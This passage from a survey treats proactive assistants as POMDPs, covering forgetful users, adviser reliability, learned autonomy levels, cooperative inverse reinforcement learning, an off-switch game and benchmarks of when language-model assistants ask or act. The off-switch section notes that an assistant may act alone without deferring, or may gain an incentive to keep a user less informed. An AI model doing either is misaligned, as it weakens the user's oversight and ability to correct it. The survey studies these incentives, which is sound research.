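Until there are enough records, the assistant can treat the error rate as part of the hidden state. Suppose it considers error rates of 10 and 40 per cent equally likely. A "far" reading then raises its belief in "late" to only 0.58, so it asks. Asking turns out 0.1 worse than delaying if the error rate is 10 per cent, and 1.15 better if it is 40 per cent. Several of the methods below extend the hidden state in this way, but this protects an assistant only against errors that its designer thought of, and neither error rate here describes a user who has left her phone at home.

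### When the user forgets

Fern and colleagues' assistant modeled the user as nearly rational and aware of the state of the world. But a user who is still at her desk at 2:58 may have forgotten her three o'clock meeting. An assistant whose model leaves out forgetting would treat this as evidence that she will be late and might delay the meeting, when a reminder would have got her there on time.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. She solves her own POMDP, but computes her belief from what she remembers, which may differ from what she saw. At each step, each relevant observation in her memory disappears with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, an observation has an 8 per cent chance of surviving five steps.

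One test of the model used a simulated T-shaped maze. The user has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to the matching arm at the top. With a perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, she looks for longer before she leaves. At θ = 0.7, she sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed a perfect memory would have to attribute her return to the room to chance or a change of goal.

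The assistant sees only her actions and has to infer both θ and what she currently remembers. It does this with a nested particle filter. Each outer particle is a guess at θ, and has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at the contents of her memory. After every action the assistant updates them:

1. It simulates how each remembered history might have changed since the last step, given the guess at θ.
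2. It works out what she would believe if she remembered that history.
3. It calculates how likely she would be, with that belief, to take the action she took.
4. It gives more weight to the guesses that made her action likely.

The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78. Some values were hard to tell apart. When the true value was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish it from 0.6, because users with either value often act alike.

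Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of something she had seen, or tell her what to do. Reminders carried a small penalty and instructions a larger one. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and instructions to moderately forgetful users, often just before they had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave instructions, since the user would probably forget a reminder by the next step.

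All the users in these tests were simulations that forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. They also believed every reminder, unlike the people in the COACH trial, who often ignored correct prompts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users, and that both the user and the assistant know how the maze works. The experiment shows that an assistant can work out a user's memory limit from behaviour when it has the right kind of model. Testing whether this kind of model is right would require a trial with people.

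### When the user's answers are unreliable

The late-user example assumed that every answer is truthful, but people are often optimistic about when they will arrive. Suppose the user always answers, but says she will be on time in half the cases where she will be late. The expected cost of asking then rises from 1.3 to 2.65, only slightly below the expected cost of 3 for doing nothing. If she made this mistake in more than 63 per cent of the cases where she will be late, doing nothing would be better than asking.

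Rosenthal and colleagues' robot estimated how accurate its helpers were. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, include the adviser's reliability in the POMDP itself, so that the agent can take it into account when it decides whether to ask. The adviser suggests an action σ in state s with probability

p(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λ · Q(s, σ))

Here Q(s, σ) is the value of the action and λ measures the adviser's reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 suggests the best action 67 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always does. The agent keeps a belief over five possible values of λ from 0 to 10. A bad suggestion lowers its estimate of λ, so it gives later suggestions less weight.

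Trusting an adviser too much can be worse than having none. In RockSample, a standard test in which a rover decides which rocks to collect, an agent without advice scored 21.6. When a mediocre adviser (λ = 1) made a suggestion at every step, an agent that overestimated the adviser's reliability (λ = 5) scored only 15.0. Agents that knew the correct value or had to learn it both scored 23.6.

In another test, called Tag, the agent chases a target and can ask for advice whenever it likes. These are the averages per round:

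| Agent | Questions, random adviser | Score, random adviser | Questions, good adviser | Score, good adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 |
| Assumes a good adviser | 21.57 | −15.01 | 3.53 | −7.34 |
| Learns reliability, assumes it is constant | 0.33 | −11.28 | 3.22 | −7.36 |
| Learns reliability, assumes it may change | 5.75 | −12.64 | 3.04 | −7.41 |

With a good adviser, the agents that had to learn the adviser's quality did almost as well as the agent that already knew the adviser was good. With a random adviser, they did worse than an agent that never asked, because they had to find out that the advice was useless. The agent that allowed for changes in the adviser's quality lost more because it kept checking whether the adviser had improved, but it adjusted faster when the quality did change during a run.

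An agent can also be too pessimistic to learn. When each question in RockSample carried a penalty of 1, neither learning agent ever asked, even when the adviser was excellent and an agent that assumed λ = 5 gained from asking. Under their initial beliefs, a question wasn't worth the penalty, so they never got the evidence that would have corrected those beliefs. An office assistant that initially expects its user's answers to be unreliable could fail to learn in the same way.

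Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried an adviser that didn't fit their formula. It gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The learning agents scored about −7.4, much better than without advice, so the method tolerated at least one kind of error in its model of the adviser. These advisers were all simulated too.

### Learning how much autonomy to take

An assistant may also be wrong about its own abilities, or about what its user will let it do. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the agent asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it. At the highest, it acts without supervision.

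The agent plans which action to take and at which level of autonomy, taking into account the burden of human help. It uses people's responses to estimate how often they will approve or override each action. Each situation has a list of allowed levels, and the agent needs a person's permission to try any other. Basich and colleagues call this rule gated exploration.

Under gated exploration, Friday would have needed permission before it could cancel meetings such as the one with the division director on its own. Basich and colleagues also limit generalisation where mistakes are dangerous. In their driving simulation, approval to edge into the oncoming lane when another car is far away doesn't count as approval when the car is closer.

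The agent provably settles on the least costly level of autonomy for every situation eventually, provided that it keeps meeting every situation, that people respond according to fixed probabilities, and that they would permit each level on the way to the best one. In a simulated delivery task on a campus, the robot asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions in the first run. By the 150th run it asked for none, did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 responses to get there, which an office user with one or two autonomy decisions a day would take months to give.

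The agent learns how much autonomy is worthwhile with a particular person. Basich and colleagues point out that someone who understands the system poorly may hold it to a lower level of autonomy than it could handle. The agent can also misinterpret good feedback. In one of their examples, a robot can open doors that need a push but not those that need a pull, and it can't tell them apart. If a person approves only the push doors, the answers look random to the robot, so it learns to rely on people for both.

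Their model assumes that the agent can observe the state, so it isn't a POMDP. An assistant that couldn't tell whether its user was busy might face an office version of the door problem, because the user would welcome its help on some days and reject it on others.

### Users who differ in skill, or who change their minds

*Modeling Human Expertise for Providing Adaptive Levels of Robot Shared Autonomy* (Milliken, 2017) treats the user's skill as the hidden state. A POMDP uses how someone drives a robot to update its belief about whether the driver is a beginner or an expert, then chooses how much the robot should help. In a study with 14 people driving a simulated robot, more help reduced collisions more for less skilled drivers than for skilled ones. In a second study, the people the model classed as beginners liked the robot's help more than the experts did. An assistant that gave everyone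 the same amount of help would therefore suit some users badly, even if it inferred their goals correctly.

Users may also change their goals because of what the assistant does. For their robot arm, Javdani and colleagues assumed that the user's goal was fixed and that she had chosen well. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. The robot must infer two hidden variables, the user's current goal and her adaptability α. If she notices that the robot is heading for a different goal, she switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps her own.

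The robot can learn α only by disagreeing with the user. Suppose it considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, and that each party can see where the other is heading. If the user keeps her goal after one disagreement, the robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If she keeps it after a second disagreement, the estimate falls to 0.17. Every step of disagreement carries a penalty, so the robot soon gives in to a stubborn user.

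In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the experimenters set the robot to treat the other one as better. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32, so the extra point justified only about three such steps. With this robot, 12 of 16 people went for the better bottle in at least one of three trials. Only 2 of 17 did so with a robot that followed the user's preference.

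People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for the better bottle. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed people's preference, but with 33 people, that comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The robot was right about the better bottle by definition, because the experimenters decided which one was better. An office assistant might be wrong about whether its user should give next week's talk. If it pressed its opinion in the same way, it would do the most harm to the users most willing to go along with it.

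### When the user reasons about the assistant

Nikolaidis and colleagues still assume that the user follows a fixed rule, switching with probability α regardless of what she expects the robot to do afterwards. Real users may learn how an assistant behaves and adjust to it, like the Electric Elves users who came to meetings early, or even exploit it.

Suppose the user discovers that the assistant delays a meeting by 15 minutes when she doesn't answer its question. She may then ignore the question whenever she wants the extra time. In the earlier example, silence raised the assistant's belief in "late" to 0.56 because late users stayed silent more often than punctual ones. If punctual users start to stay silent just as often, the assistant can no longer infer anything from silence. But it still raises its belief to 0.56 and delays the meeting, at an expected cost of 3.1 instead of the 2.3 it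 calculates.

Logs from before the assistant was deployed could not have shown this, because the users are responding to the assistant's policy. New data would help only for a while, because if the assistant learned the new rate and stopped delaying meetings, users would have a reason to start answering again.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second decision-maker. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behavior, usually assuming that they act as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version (CIRL), a person and a robot choose actions in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ represents the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each value. Models of this kind are called assistance games.

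Because the robot's reward depends on the person's preferences, the robot gains by learning them and the person gains by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

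The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues is a special case of this game in which θ is the user's goal, except that it treats the user as part of the environment. It can learn from her actions but can't represent her choosing an action in order to be understood.

### Reducing the game to a POMDP

In general, a problem with two agents that know different things is a decentralised POMDP, the hardest kind in the earlier table of complexity results. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a POMDP with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both the robot and the person see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The hidden state combines the world state with θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| states. The robot needs to remember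 only the current world state and its belief about θ.

The coordinator has many more actions to choose from than either party. If the person has |A_H| actions and there are |Θ| possible preferences, there are |A_H| to the power |Θ| rules for assigning an action to each preference, and each rule can be paired with any of the robot's actions. With three actions each and ten possible preferences, the coordinator has 177,147 choices at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that this reduction is practical only for very small problems, and that the resulting policy is optimal only if the person always picks the best action.

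An office user might not meet other assumptions. Her preferences have to stay the same, and she has to know them, but she may not know whether she wants to give a talk until she sees the date. She and the assistant also have to follow policies that fit together. Suppose they agree that she will answer its question only if she is on time. Silence then means that she is late, so the arrangement works as well as if she always answered truthfully, and she doesn't have to type while driving. If the assistant follows this rule but nobody has told her about it, and she answers at the original rates, the assistant will treat silence as certain proof that she is late when the true probability is 0.56.

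Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this objection. They say that programming both parties to follow a joint policy is clearly infeasible, and they leave open how two independent parties could arrive at policies that suit each other. They suggest the solution could still help train people to teach robots better.

Their experiment indicates that full agreement may not be necessary. A simulated person guided a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable, while the robot assumed that she was collecting as much reward as she could. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better afterwards when she chose a route that showed it more of the valuable areas than when she behaved as it assumed. The robot learned best from these routes when it expected her to be moderately imperfect. If it expected perfection, many different sets of preferences would have produced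 the same route, so she couldn't show it which set she had.

### When an assistant that knows something should defer

In CIRL, only the person has private information, but an office assistant usually has some too, such as a traffic report or a reply from another attendee. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies when such an assistant should let its user decide. The assistant can take the one available action, switch itself off, or wait for the user, who then allows the action or switches the assistant off. The two see different evidence about the state but receive the same payoff.

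In an earlier version of the game, the user knew everything the assistant knew, and the assistant could always trust a rational user with the decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant's evidence adds nothing to the user's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits for her. They also prove that there is an optimal pair in which it never waits if her evidence adds nothing to its own. Neither result requires either party to know the full state.

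When each knows something the other doesn't, the best policy may be to wait in some cases and act alone in others. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

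| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. Legacy code does little damage on the wrong version, and asking about it would lead a user with version 1.0 to refuse code that would have worked.

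The assistant could fix this by telling her which type of code it has. She could then refuse both bad combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is again an optimal policy in which it always defers.

In some games, giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less often, because the two can then reach a better result that requires the assistant to act alone in some cases. Letting the assistant send a few more messages, but not enough to describe everything it knows, can have the same effect. These changes never lower the payoff if both parties play optimally. But if the user ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to ask, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An assistant that chose what to show such a user could have an incentive to keep her less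 informed.

Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational user and no penalty for asking questions. If there is a penalty, an assistant may have reason to act alone even when its user knows more. In the late-user example, the user knows whether she will be late, yet the assistant delays the meeting without asking once its belief that she will be late is above 0.75.

They also assume that both parties know how the payoffs depend on the state. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 actually does 10 units of damage instead of 1. An assistant that runs legacy code without asking then averages a payoff of −0.5. If it waited every time, a user who knew about the damage would refuse on both versions, for a payoff of 0. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs can include that doubt in the hidden state. Otherwise, the assistant will act alone in cases where the user could have caught the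 designer's mistake.

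## Do assistants built on language models need a POMDP?

All the models so far start from lists of states, actions and observations. Nobody can write such lists for an assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The user can tell it anything, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but a planner that treated each reply as a separate observation would still face far more than the five observations that made the office problem so hard. The assistant's actions are open-ended too, because it can write any message, click anywhere on a screen, or call a tool, another program that sends an email or changes a calendar.

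In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how such agents usually choose their next action, based on the goal, the interaction history and whatever they have saved in memory. The model takes text and screenshots as input and outputs an action. This loop requires neither a probability for each user state nor a policy that a solver has worked out in advance.

In principle, the agent loses nothing by not computing a belief, because a belief only summarises the history, which the agent can read directly. It is still unclear how well the model draws conclusions from that history.

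### Description, planner and test environment

Papers on language-model agents often mention POMDPs, mostly to describe the agent's situation. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers usually formulate an agent's interaction with its environment as a POMDP, where the agent must maintain a belief. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the agent's "state" is the current observation together with the interaction history. Using a POMDP this way specifies what the agent can and can't see, and doesn't require anyone to estimate a transition function.

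*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why work on language-model agents rarely takes the POMDP mathematics further. Classical POMDP methods assume an explicit model of the environment, which these agents generally lack. The agents may also be unsure whether their own reasoning is correct, and the standard POMDP leaves out that uncertainty.

An assistant uses a POMDP as a planner when it estimates a belief about the hidden state and uses that belief to compare actions. Researchers can also use a POMDP as a training or test environment by building a simulated world with a hidden state and scoring assistants in it. Those assistants may not use a POMDP to choose their actions, so the statement that an agent "operates in a POMDP" reveals little about how it decides whether to ask or act.

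### Stepping in or staying silent

The survey by Tang and colleagues uses a POMDP as what they call an "analytical language", without assuming that existing systems solve one. Their hidden state has five parts:

- the environment and the progress of the task
- the user's goals and preferences
- whether she needs help, and how urgently
- her attention, workload and openness to interruption
- long-term outcomes that she would endorse, including the quality of her relationship with the assistant

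Most of the earlier models omit the last part. An assistant that writes all of a user's reports may save her an hour today but leave her more dependent on it than she would like.

At each moment, the assistant chooses to stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can turn down, such as a draft or a suggestion, while acting means using a tool, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. The assistant also chooses the content and the channel, which can matter as much as the choice of mode. Tang and colleagues don't rank the modes by autonomy, since a question adds to the user's mental effort while an action may reduce it.

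The assistant then compares its best permitted intervention with silence:

advantage = max over permitted a of Q(b, a) − Q(b, silent)

Q is the value of an action at belief b if the assistant chooses well afterwards. The assistant intervenes only if the advantage is positive.

Whether a reminder is worth sending depends on how likely the user is to forget the meeting, as well as on whether she needs to be there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a meeting does her 10 units of harm and the annoyance of a reminder does 0.5. If she forgets one meeting in five, a reminder gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 units on average. If she forgets one in fifty, it loses 0.3, although she needs to be at the meeting just as much. The assistant can also stay silent at 2:50 and remind her at 2:57 if she is still at her desk, which makes the earlier reminder harder to justify.

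### Permission is not a belief

Suppose the assistant has suggested new times for 40 team meetings, and the user has accepted every one. It may now assign a 99 per cent probability to her being happy for it to move the next meeting itself. Under Tang and colleagues' rules, it still needs permission to do so.

They keep permission in a record separate from the belief about the user's state. The record lists what the assistant may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. Anything the user does can change the belief, including accepting, ignoring or undoing a suggestion. The record changes only when the system verifies that she has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. If she writes "I love it when you sort this out", the assistant learns something about her willingness, but the record doesn't change unless the system verifies the remark as consent. The assistant can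 ask her, and her answer might give it permission until the end of the month to move team meetings.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for acting without permission, but a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any finite penalty. Varakantham's infinite penalty avoids that, but it lets the assistant act only when it is certain. The permission record doesn't have this problem because the assistant can read it rather than assign probabilities to its contents.

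Someone still has to decide how finely the record divides permissions, such as whether permission to move a meeting also covers cancelling it. Tang and colleagues suggest separate levels for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to other people and irreversible commitments. They acknowledge that repeated confirmation adds to the burden of asking, so a very fine division could make the assistant tiresome.

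### What an assistant doesn't learn by staying silent

An assistant learns something when the user rejects a poor suggestion, but if it stays silent, it usually can't find out whether she would have welcomed help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback.

Suppose an assistant could offer help at 1,000 moments. It offers help at the 100 that look most promising, and the user accepts 80 times. The acceptance rate is 80 per cent whether she needed help at none of the other 900 moments or at 90 of them. An assistant that learns only from acceptances will increasingly offer help when she is most likely to accept it.

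The assistant could occasionally offer help at random when it would otherwise stay silent. If it did so in 5 per cent of the 900 moments, it would make about 45 extra offers. Four or five acceptances would suggest about 90 missed needs, since each offer represents 20 moments. This works only if the assistant records the probability with which it made each offer. If the assistant never made offers in such moments, reweighting the log cannot recover their value. Tang and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind where ethics and safety allow.

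Lateness is an easier case, because the user either turns up on time or doesn't, whatever the assistant did.

Most tests of assistants can't measure the effect of intervening either. Of 13 representative studies and datasets in Tang and colleagues' survey, four use constructed cases and four replay recordings, in which the user can't react to what the assistant does. Three use simulations. Only two involve people using a working system, one with 12 participants for about an hour and the other with 1,508 students over a semester. None follows individual users over the long term.

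### A simulated phone

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARE, a test environment with a simulated user who can react. It imitates a phone with nine everyday apps, including email, a calendar, messages and shopping, and its benchmark has 143 tasks. In a typical task, the user has a half-finished shopping list, and her roommate texts that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

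Nathani and colleagues describe PARE as a Stackelberg POMDP, named after an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The user is the leader, who knows her goal and has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a real person would. The assistant sees her actions and can read every app directly, but it doesn't know her goal. At each turn, it can look things up, wait or propose a task. If she accepts, it carries out the task on its own.

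Each accepted proposal earns 1 and each rejection subtracts 1, with a separate reward at the end if the user has achieved her goal. Nathani and colleagues suggest that others could train assistants on these rewards. They themselves used PARE only for testing, with ordinary language models that had no POMDP solver. The model GPT-5-mini played the user, and each assistant attempted every task four times:

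| Assistant | Average success | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
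| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The last three are small enough to run on a phone, which Nathani and colleagues prefer for privacy. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score of 42 per cent is probably out of date.

Whether the user accepts a proposal is better evidence of how well the assistant inferred the user's goal than whether the assistant completes the task. The user accepted nearly as many proposals from Qwen as from Gemini 3 Flash, but Qwen succeeded less than half as often, so its main difficulty was carrying out the task.

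Some proposals came too early. The user sees only a shortened notification of a new email, while the assistant sees the full text. The assistant may therefore propose a meeting before she has read the request for one, which makes it harder for her to say yes. She initially ignored 18 per cent of Claude's proposals and 75 per cent of Gemma's while she went to find out more.

The scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a test on 50 of the tasks, Claude's proposals had an acceptance rate of 80 per cent when GPT-5-mini played the user and 50 per cent when Claude did. The ranking of assistants by success rate also changes, although Nathani and colleagues say it stays the same. Claude led Gemini 3 Flash by 45.5 to 35 per cent with GPT-5-mini as the user, tied with it at 26 per cent with Claude as the user, and trailed it by 36.5 to 44.5 per cent with Qwen. Real users could well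 produce a different ranking again.

### When a question comes too late

PARE tests when to offer help, but its assistants have no separate action for asking a question. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied questions using 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, such as what the user wanted or which data to use. In more than 6,000 runs, they supplied the information from the start, at a chosen point, or never. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at asking for it.

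On a set of short tasks with software tools, these were the average chances that at least one of three attempts would succeed:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

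An early answer about the goal almost doubled the chance of success. An answer that came 30 per cent of the way through the task gave only about a quarter of that gain. Early answers about input data helped less, but their benefit fell more slowly with delay, perhaps because the agent could find some of the data by looking around. Each average covers only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the figures are rough.

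Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60 per cent of them did, an answer can be worth at most 40 per cent of its initial value. The paper also says that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but its results include an exception. When the missing information was a rule for a code repair, supplying it after 90 per cent of the work still gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it.

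In a further 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, too late to help much with a missing goal. They call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every session had something missing, although an agent could complete some of the tasks without it.

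### Working out what a question is worth

An assistant could instead estimate the value of information before it asks. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR. They begin with an assistance game like that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and fix a model of how the user behaves, which turns the game into a POMDP. Solvers such as SARSOP, POMCP and DESPOT can't handle goals written in ordinary language, so a language model does each part of the calculation:

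1. It proposes a handful of things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become the weights of a belief.
2. For a possible question, it picks one of these meanings, plays a user who has it in mind, and answers. It then updates the weights and finds a good action for the new belief.
3. It averages the results over the possible answers, subtracts the burden of the question and the reply, and compares the total with the value of acting now.

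As an invented example, suppose a user writes "Move my three o'clock", and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to moving the meeting to later today, 0.3 to tomorrow and 0.1 to another room. The right action is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, so acting on the best guess has an expected value of 0.6. If a question and its answer reduce the value of the right action by 0.15, asking first is worth 0.85, so the assistant asks.

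Now suppose she can correct a mistake, but doing so reduces the reward by 0.2. Acting first is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the assistant should act without asking. But if a wrong move also sends confusing messages to a dozen colleagues, reducing the reward by another 0.3, acting first is worth only 0.8 and asking is better again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a set of ambiguous questions and on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. On ADAPT, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for the kinds of user it had examples of and 56 per cent for new kinds. A model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six points. Without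 the examples it only matched that assistant, so the six points probably came from knowledge of earlier users. It still asked only an eleventh as many questions.

The test with ambiguous questions helps separate the benefit of an explicit belief from the benefit of calculating the value of questions. Two other methods used the same kind of belief but asked questions to reduce uncertainty. Their accuracy was close to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Calculating the value of a question therefore mainly reduced how many questions the user had to answer. Assistants with no explicit belief asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers.

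Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not fix this. At every setting above "low", the second of five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whatever it had assumed the question was.

Language models simulated the users in both tests. In the question-answering test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and on ADAPT it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

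Other researchers have arrived at similar rules. The method in *Value of Information* (2026) keeps asking the most valuable question it can find until none is worth asking or it reaches a fixed limit. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret, the loss a person expects from acting on a wrong guess, to model when people ask for clarification.

### Knowing that a question is unnecessary

The strongest models seem to have the opposite fault when the options are laid out for them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment, with one fact missing or one requirement in doubt. If some choice is acceptable whatever the missing fact is, the model should act. If each possibility calls for a different choice, it should ask. If no choice meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change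 to them.

For example, an assistant may not know whether a colleague prefers two o'clock or three. If a room is free only at four, knowing the preference has no value because the assistant should book four o'clock either way.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made the right kind of decision on 92.6 per cent of 4,320 problems. It should have acted on half of the problems, and 303 of its 321 errors were on that half. It got 14 per cent of these problems wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent of the problems that needed a question or a change. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it should have acted.

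The wording of the task had a large effect. Astra got both problems right in 76.7 per cent of closely matched pairs, where one problem called for action and the other did not. This rose to 98.3 per cent when Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what the answer had to contain, though the facts about the preferences stayed the same.

### Is an explicit belief still necessary?

One position is that a capable model infers enough from context and doesn't need a separate belief. Astra's near-perfect score with clear instructions supports this. Astra also completed 99 per cent of 540 problems in which it first had to ask a question or propose a change and then use the reply. In PARE, Claude had 78 per cent of its proposals accepted without computing a belief, and the small models did worse, so better models may need less help. REVOIR relies on the same ability, because a language model supplies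 its list of possible meanings, and reweighting can't add the right meaning if the list lacks it.

But Li and colleagues' problems list the known preferences and clearly mark what is missing. They involve no user whose attention or intentions the model has to infer, so Astra's score is weak evidence of how well an assistant that watches someone work would perform.

The first argument for representing uncertainty explicitly is that the models' decisions are unstable. On the same set of tasks, the share of sessions with a question ranged from zero to 52 per cent across models. Changing the required answer format changed Astra's decisions, and more reasoning made other models ask less. If an assistant had an explicit belief about the user's state and explicit costs, its designer could at least see why it had asked.

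Asking questions doesn't guarantee that an assistant learns the right thing, either. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three models had to find out a person's true goals, with another language model answering for the person. Of the questions Qwen, one of the three, asked, fewer than 20 per cent were purely about clarifying goals.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that an assistant needs to know where its doubt comes from as well as have a good estimate of what the user wants. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that a user wants the blinds closed. If she closed them on 3 of 5 afternoons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.88, and asking what she usually likes could teach it a lot. If she closed them on 120 of 200, the interval is 0.53 to 0.67. The doubt then comes mainly from variation in her choices, and the same question would waste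 her time. The assistant could instead close the blinds, which she can easily reverse, or ask whether she is working at her screen today. An and colleagues offer no experiment. A POMDP can represent the two sources of doubt by treating her long-run habit as part of the hidden state.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tries a simpler version of this idea. A summary in the model's instructions labels each preference, for instance as established or revised, and the model chooses among five strategies, including acting on the preference and asking about it. The labels carry some of the information in a POMDP's belief without using probabilities.

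If an assistant uses probabilities, they have to be calibrated, so that things it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. REVOIR's weights come from a language model's own scores and are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text because typing errors and text length often affect them.

Suppose the assistant in the late-user example reports a probability of 0.9 whenever the true probability is 0.7. It delays the meeting, at an expected cost of 1.9, when asking a user who is sure to answer would have cost 1.7. With enough records of who arrived on time, a designer could discover the error and correct 0.9 to 0.7. But there may be no record of whether the user wanted help that the assistant never offered.
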